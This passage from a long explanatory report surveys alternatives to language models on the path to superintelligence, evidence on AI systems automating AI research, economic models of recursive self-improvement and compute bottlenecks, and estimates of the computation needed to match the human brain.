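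Long plans are much harder. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10^20 possible 20-step plans. LeCun proposes hierarchical planning, in which the system first chooses large steps, such as getting to the airport, and then works out the small ones. In principle the same method could plan a product launch. But Transformer notes that planning with world models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had no plans to earn revenue when it raised its billion dollars.

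Other companies build world models that do generate pixels. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, says that such systems, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. World models will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

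### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI can make only limited progress by learning from human data. Unlike language models, the agents they propose would learn mostly by trial and error, from long streams of their own actions and the results. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of their answers.

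AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017, is still the clearest success. The team gave it only the rules of chess, and it began by making random moves. After about four hours of playing itself on thousands of chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. In 2025 a DeepMind team that included Silver built a system that discovered its own reinforcement learning rule from the experience of many agents. The new rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

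Silver has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion in April 2026. It had no product by mid-2026, and Transformer expected one to take a long time. Neither Ineffable nor Sutton's Oak Lab appears to have shown an agent that learns a broad range of skills this way.

Board games make trial and error unusually easy. Even random play ends in a win or a loss, so the system gets a useful signal from its first game. In most work, random attempts rarely produce such a signal. If an agent had to discover one correct 20-character computer command by pressing keys at random on a 30-key keyboard, it would need about 30^20, or 3×10^29, attempts. Language models avoid this problem through pretraining.

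Experience is also slow to collect outside simulators. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo's driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, since the learner also draws on a childhood of seeing and moving, and a brain shaped by evolution. But it shows how much current methods would have to improve before an agent could learn medicine or management mainly by practising.

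### Brain-like and analogue hardware

Other researchers want to change the chips, because ordinary accelerators use much of their time and energy moving data between memory and processor. A brain stores and processes information in the same place, and it runs on about 20 watts.

Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement. They put memory beside many simple artificial neurons, each of which sends a signal, called a spike, only when its input passes a threshold. Idle parts use little power. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. That is a little over 1% as many neurons as a human brain has, and each is far simpler than a real one.

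Analogue chips let physics do the arithmetic. The chip stores each parameter as the conductance G of a tiny device, which is how easily current flows through it, and applies each input as a voltage V. The current through a device is G × V, and currents that meet in a wire add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

With 0.2 volts across a conductance of 3 microsiemens and 0.5 volts across one of 4 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 microamps. A grid of these devices multiplies a whole table of parameters by a list of inputs at once, and this kind of multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation.

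In 2023 IBM used analogue chips, each with 35 million memory devices, to recognise speech almost as accurately as ordinary software. A trillion-parameter model would need nearly 30,000 such chips, even at one device per parameter. The devices are noisy and their conductances drift. This is a bigger problem for training a model than for running one, because training depends on tiny, precise adjustments.

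Genewein and colleagues speculate that spiking neurons or analogue computing could greatly improve energy efficiency. If new chips did the same work with a hundredth of the energy, the one-gigawatt training run would need ten megawatts. But the developer could train an ordinary language model on those chips, so they might well strengthen the present approach.

### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation would copy a working brain instead of designing an intelligence. Its appeal is that researchers would need to understand only how the brain's parts behave and connect, not how it thinks.

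Technicians first scan a brain by preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its connections, called synapses, and people correct its mistakes. Next, researchers have to model how every type of neuron and synapse responds to signals. Finally, a computer runs the model with simulated senses and a body.

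The most complete maps of adult brains are of fruit flies. In October 2025, a team led by researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and in Cambridge released a wiring map of a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, which have about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or half a million times as many. When scientists from Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, the images took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 billion terabytes. Correcting an earlier fly map took roughly 33 person-years, and at the same rate a human brain would take about 20 million. Better software should reduce this enormously.

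A wiring map also doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how hormones and other chemicals change the neurons' behaviour, or how connections change with learning. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built a simulated network from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion by adjusting the neurons' unknown properties. The simulated neurons then behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

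A working emulation of a person would be human-level from the start, and many fast copies of it might be enough for superintelligence. But the largest complete brain map today is half a million times too small, so emulation seems the least likely of these alternatives to arrive first.

### Can a system trained on human concepts form new ones?

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's report on ASI, says language models face an "abstraction barrier" however large or well organised they become. They learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. They can recombine these concepts very quickly, but may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Lerchner goes further and argues that computation can never do this without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality.

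Genewein and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a modern model trained on as many tokens as usual, but only on text whose science predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably right, but the test is very demanding. Newton published the law of gravitation in 1687, and Einstein finished general relativity in 1915. In between, generations of people did experiments, built instruments and invented mathematics. No person with only a pre-Newtonian library could have reached general relativity either. A fairer question is whether a group of models could do it with laboratories and enough time.

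Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation, often from very little evidence. Einstein needed abduction because too few observations conflicted with Newton's theory for induction to work, and a theory's starting assumptions can't be deduced. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not have come up with them. Zahavy suggests that physically consistent world models might provide the connection to the senses that language models lack.

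Ding and Wang (2026), two researchers at Alibaba, propose a less mysterious version of the barrier in *Grounded Scaling*. They argue that even a perfect imitator of human text will inherit human concepts and lack evidence that a new concept fits the world. A system could get that evidence by acting and checking the results. They prefer evidence from commercial supply networks, such as whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives. That choice suits their employer's business, but the general point is sensible. On this view, the barrier is a need for experiments rather than a limit on computation, and experiments would take time however fast the AI could think.

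### The evidence from new discoveries

Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what people have written. Genewein and colleagues list a proof, checked in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, alongside the Navier–Stokes result and the hundreds of other papers. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 (2026) writes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese account of a report in Nature, that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance. The AI introduced some small new abstractions to reach its answer. But Mullainathan also pointed out that, unlike Einstein, it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

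That contrast may be too sharp, because Einstein also relied on existing ideas, including a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed decades earlier. New concepts seem to range from small to fundamental, and AI has clearly produced some of the smaller ones. But all of these systems could draw on the whole of modern mathematics, so their success can't show whether they could have invented its foundations.

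AlphaZero is a more direct problem for the strong form of Lerchner's argument, because computation alone produced concepts that experts found new and useful. AlphaZero learned without human games. Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from its network and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related positions. Chess has exact rules, however, and learning it did not involve choosing what to measure.

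It is hard to tell whether a model's idea is new when nobody knows everything the model was trained on. The start-up Unreasonable Labs combines language models with an explicit, changeable graph of concepts, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. The company says that when its system was given the task of designing a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, it proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a similar design when the publication Transformer gave it the same task, and scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades.

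### Models that have read only old text

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity. Several groups have since trained models on old text, but none of these models has come close to that result.

Such a model has to be trained from scratch. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably. Modern AI systems that read old pages can also insert modern facts, so some researchers use older character-recognition software. Later text still gets into the training data despite these precautions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing models for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training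 data included later text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of some observations that led to modern physics. In response to a question about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it. Hla reports that the model mostly failed, and imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

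Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, gave it a few Python programs as examples and up to 100 attempts at each new problem. It wrote some correct programs, although its training text came from before digital computers. This is striking generalisation, but the examples supplied the new concepts. Some later text leaked into Talkie's training data too, and it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

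Smaller experiments show the difference between learning a concept from examples and inventing it. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 to add and subtract the digits one to nine, then tested them on problems with zero, such as 3 − 3. The models failed, even though their training data included the symbol 0 at the end of numbers like 10. They did not have this trouble when the researchers left out a different digit. They improved a lot after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models first trained on English text without mathematical symbols needed about half as many. People took more than two thousand years to get from the first placeholder symbols to a formal definition of zero as a number.

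*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters that learned astronomy from texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it could not argue for the claim. A version trained without the astronomy texts made such statements more often, so they were probably chance combinations of words, not discoveries.

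All of these models are tiny by current standards. Talkie's training took about 6 × 13×10^9 × 260×10^9 ≈ 2×10^22 FLOP, one 25,000th of Grok 4's. Even GPT-3, which used over ten times as much compute as Talkie, would be a poor guide to what today's language models can discover. The old-text models also lack the long reinforcement learning that made recent models good at mathematics, so their failures are weak evidence of a barrier. A better test may be difficult, because so little old text survives that a model of modern size would have to be trained on it many times over or on synthetic text.

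### The case for staying with language models

People who favour language models can point out that no other design has worked at a comparable scale. Language models have proved famous theorems and can finish software tasks that take people days. The strongest rival designs have controlled a robot arm, mastered a set of games and simulated a fly's eye.

Developers of large language models also keep adopting ideas from rival designs. Reinforcement learning was DeepMind's main alternative before it became a standard stage in training language models, and developers could likewise use world models to give agents realistic places to practise. Researchers are studying possible successors to the transformer, the network design used in nearly all language models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to work on this.

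It is less clear whether language models already contain good world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the positions of the pieces. But Transformer reports that another model, which predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, had an internal map full of impossible streets. Mullainathan and colleagues found a similar fault in a model trained on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model had in effect learned a different, wrong law for each solar system. Accurate prediction evidently does not guarantee a sound understanding of causes, though neither of the two flawed models was a frontier system.

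The most successful design today may not be the most successful in the long run. By 1971 most of the field had abandoned neural networks in favour of hand-written rules, yet neural networks are now the basis of almost everything in AI. Hassabis puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas at about 50%. That estimate seems more reasonable than confidence either way, and a missing idea could well be added to language models.

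### What would still run in a data centre

Some of these designs would replace language models but not the buildings that house them.

| Design | What it would replace | What it would run on |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA and other world models | Next-token prediction as the main way to learn | Ordinary accelerators, with video and robots for data |
| Learning from experience | Human text as the main source of knowledge | Ordinary accelerators, with simulators or real trials |
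| Neurosymbolic AI | Reasoning by a neural network alone | Ordinary accelerators and processors |
| Neuromorphic and analogue chips | The accelerators | New chips, perhaps in the same buildings |
| Whole-brain emulation | Training from data | Probably a large data centre, after years of laboratory scanning |

If LeCun or Silver built a superintelligence, critics of language models would be right about current methods. But the system would still be a large neural network trained on many thousands of accelerators, and the companies with the most chips would be well placed to copy it. Even a human brain emulation would need a lot of digital computing. Only special hardware would threaten the investment in today's data centres, and mainly if the new chips could both train and run models.

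## AI systems that do AI research

If language models do lack a big idea or two, an AI system might find them. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the companies hope to hand much of the remaining research over to it too. This would set off the feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even if AI did all the research, progress would slow down if new ideas got harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved. They call an acceleration self-sustaining only if progress keeps getting faster without adding chips or people.

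### Which parts of research AI can do

A typical AI research project starts with an idea. Someone writes code to test it, runs an experiment, interprets the result and chooses what to try next.

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed a much smaller share of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, but that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

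Agents can also run many experiments themselves. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model, which OpenAI said saved its researchers several weeks. Agents are less reliable at debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

Choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results takes what researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments and interpreting results on eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported the result, so the tested model's coding ability did not affect the comparison. Each attempt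 could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same rules and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline.

Each model's efficiency was scored by comparing its speed with an expert's. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain result and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more in speed than in the quality of the solutions they eventually reach.

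The tasks suited AI because they gave quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Models were also less careful than humans in interpreting results. The strongest human runs first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

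The models' ability to produce new ideas is harder to assess. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so five days with one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent one.

The AI company Prime Intellect held a contest in which models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. However, the ingredients of the winning recipes all resembled published ones. Training a model to have better ideas may not be easy. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's average idea but not its best ones, because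 the model settled on simple ideas.

Models are also mediocre judges of other people's ideas. A benchmark from Anthropic contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the one experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, while guessing would score about 50%.

### Two whole projects

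In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents complete research projects. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips to produce a paper on each question. The original researchers graded the results as if for a leading conference and gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

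The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

Their judgement was much worse. They began with hypotheses similar to the human researchers', but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents had more than half of their model budget left at the end. The AI reviewers they used made largely the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

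Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and the models are no longer the newest. But the pattern fits the other tests. As of late 2026, AI can do most of the coding and can run experiments with little help. It chooses good next experiments when it has a clear score to improve, but it has trouble deciding which idea is worth pursuing or when a result is good enough.

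### A model of the loop

Suppose that these weaknesses disappear and AI does all the research. Economists have a simple model of what might happen next. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much AI a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let E be research effort. Then:

growth rate of S ∝ E^λ / S^β

As with groups of agents, λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

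With AI doing the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to S, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, doubling S multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. With λ = 1 and β = 1.43, the next doubling takes 35% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes a year by assumption.

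| Doubling | Time with β = 0.8 | Time with β = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 16.2 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 3.3 years |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 15 years |
| 20th | 0.9 months | 288 years |

With β = 0.8, even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than eight years in total. Nothing real can double without limit, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies a version of the model with random variation, notes that researchers treat this point as a breakdown of the model, not a prediction. The model is useful for showing that a modest change in β separates an explosion from stagnation.

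### What the estimates say

Progress in AI research accelerates if the ratio λ/β, usually written r, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the examples, r is 1.25 and 0.70.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. In the table's example with β = 0.8, reaching that speed would take about seven years, so the forecast is very sensitive to its inputs even when r is above 1.

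The estimates of r are weak, mainly because researchers have to infer it from two uncertain growth rates. If progress has been steady, then:

r = ln(yearly growth in software efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both grown threefold a year, which makes r exactly 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list include 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale and tenfold a year for the whole development process. With threefold growth in effort, these give r values of 0.83 and 2.1. Research effort is just as hard to measure, because companies do not publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

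Past progress also may not show what AI systems doing research would achieve. People made past software advances while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so some of the gains that the model attributes to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies including *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) for a more limited conclusion, that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without an additional feedback loop such as AI doing research.

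In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the model to other industries, whose growth can pay for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years. They chose the simulation's settings to match trends in AI progress, so the result depends on the same uncertain data.

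### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how far today's partly automated research is from sustaining itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. They estimate from reported productivity gains that each point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so a tenfold efficiency gain would make it about e^(0.09 × 15) ≈ 3.9 times as productive. With r at 1, keeping up the pace would require ten times as much research effort, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. It would become self-sustaining if each point made research about 15% more productive.

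The 9% figure depends heavily on self-reported productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for its Mythos Preview model, but neither result is a controlled measurement.

The calculation also leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn find that recent models' experimental efficiency doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point is like having 15% more computing power for experiments. They calculate that if this carried over to real laboratories and AI directed everything, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of research spending, the loop would be much weaker and could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

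Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI's ability to pick worthwhile problems, which they did not test, improves as quickly as its ability to design experiments.

### When the chips run out

A million AI researchers would not be much use if they all had to wait for the same chips, and the supply of chips cannot grow as quickly as a laboratory can copy software.

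Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and both start with equal weight, useful research effort is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If a laboratory gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more chips, the rise in its research effort depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If σ is 2.58, effort rises about 330-fold, because researchers can make up for scarce experiments by planning them better. If σ is 0.5, effort at most doubles, and if σ is close to zero, it hardly rises.

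*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies shifted heavily from staff to compute as computing became cheaper relative to wages, and the paper's basic model gave σ = 2.58.

They then changed how they measured compute. A realistic experiment may need more compute as frontier models grow, so they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and this version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the same data, a software explosion looks possible when compute is measured as raw computing power, but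 very unlikely when it is measured in near-frontier experiments.

Neither result deserves much confidence. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The true ratio may have been very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of these categories.

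The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Scaling laws make some extrapolation possible, but when a technique's benefit depends on scale, a laboratory needs expensive tests to confirm it.

AI may also learn to do research with fewer experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model, Opus 5.0, think at length between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no improvement. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in advance. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise makes unavoidable. At the current rate, models would close 90% of that gap by late 2030. Researchers could then make more progress with each chip, but they would still need to test some surprising ideas.

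### Delays and stubborn tasks

Even with plenty of chips, each turn of the loop takes time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per turn quickly shrinks towards zero. Suppose each new generation takes three months to train, and the four generations in a year improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Software would be 1,024 times better after a year. This growth is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Developers could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

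Progress can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the process. If training a model consisted of two jobs that cost $50 each, and AI made one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost would fall from $100 to $50.50, making the process less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that stall in this way, because AI is better at improving things that are easy to measure. For a spurt to continue, AI would have to start improving the other parts too.

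The growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, which gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Increases in research per chip help less and less if people remain essential for the other tasks. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot be used to determine whether chips would limit progress.

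An acceleration in coding, mathematics and AI research might not be enough for superintelligence, because it might not spread to work where feedback is slow or unclear. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop can be self-sustaining in these narrow abilities while broader abilities improve at an ordinary pace. This would produce AI systems that are extraordinary at AI research, but they would still have to find a way to train systems for everything else.

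The research organisation Forethought also considers loops in which AI improves hardware. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The loops judged more likely to sustain an acceleration are also slower, because building factories takes years.

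### Has the loop already sped things up?

Capability scores began rising faster at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both accelerations, and help from AI could also explain at least the one at Anthropic.

The size of the recent change is uncertain. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, some of the apparent speed-up in research came from releasing a bigger model. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right that progress is now about twice as fast, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

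The timing of OpenAI's speed-up makes reinforcement learning a much better explanation than AI assistance. In 2024 AI systems could do very little research by themselves, and even at the start of 2025 they wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code. The evidence is more balanced for Anthropic, whose scores accelerated around the time its models became useful research assistants.

A rough calculation suggests that AI help could be large enough to matter. Suppose researchers' work accounts for a third of research spending and AI makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's figure implies. If labour and compute can partly replace each other (σ = 1), total research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the factor is 1.26. Hiring must also explain some of the change, since two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned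 it.

Reinforcement learning probably caused most of the speed-up at OpenAI and some of it at Anthropic, and AI assistance has probably added a growing share in 2026. Reinforcement learning already uses a large part of training compute, so it cannot expand much faster than the total for long. If progress sped up again without a new training method or a burst of hiring, AI assistance would be the most likely cause.

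### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam makes the case against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but calculates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also doubts that swarms of agents would reach superintelligence.

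Naam argues in part that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive numbers, such as the amount of code AI writes, translate into much smaller gains in progress. Ideas get harder to find, and laboratories have needed exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, so better AI assistants may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. This would explain how AI can do so much more of the work without causing a runaway acceleration.

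Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop is too weak today, but the gap is much smaller by their numbers. The loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong, going from 9% to 15% per point. Naam's article draws on their model, so the disagreement is largely about the data that go into it. Jaffe and Sherburn's results, published the following month, suggest that better experiments could strengthen the loop in a way that Cunningham and colleagues did not count.

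Another reply is that the loop's present strength is weak evidence of its strength after full automation. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed largely unsupervised rose 26-fold in five months. It cannot keep rising at that rate, but a measurement from early 2026 could be badly out of date by 2027. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

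Noah Smith, who introduced Naam's article, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and doubts that it matters much, since AI is already improving so quickly. He has a point if the question is whether superintelligence is possible, but a change that took months would leave people far less time to adapt than one that took decades. Naam is probably right that AI research cannot yet sustain its own acceleration, but his estimate of a factor of 5 to 10 seems too confident given how little the laboratories publish. If the software loop remains too weak to sustain acceleration, AI research will still get faster as AI improves, but the date of any superintelligence will depend much more on how much compute it needs.

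## How much compute would be enough, and what no computer could do

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Forecasters have tried to estimate it from the human brain, from evolution and from trends in loss, and their answers differ by a factor of more than ten billion. Theory gives no better figure, but it describes an ideal that more compute could approach and some limits that no amount of compute would remove.

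### The brain as a yardstick

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. The main estimate is based on the number of signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

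Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second a brain does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. The one-gigawatt training run uses 4,000 times as many. During training, the site performs about 5×10^20 useful FLOP per second, the same rate as 500,000 such brains. The table repeats the calculation for Carlsmith's other figures.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years (FLOP) | One-gigawatt run, in 30-year lives | Brains the site could match in speed |
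|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 400,000 | 50 million |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 4,000 | 500,000 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

Another method is to estimate how much computation the retina does and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that it does 10^9 calculations a second. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals in more detail need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. The brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's figure, but 10^16 to 10^20 from the networks. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight, since the networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

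Physics suggests an upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3×10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many operations a second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such a bound.

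Memory also limits how many different brains the site could emulate. At one byte per synapse, one brain's connections would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. If the site's 500,000 accelerators had 200 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold only 100 to 1,000 different brains, far fewer than their speed would allow. This limit matters less for AI agents, because copies of one model can share the same stored parameters.

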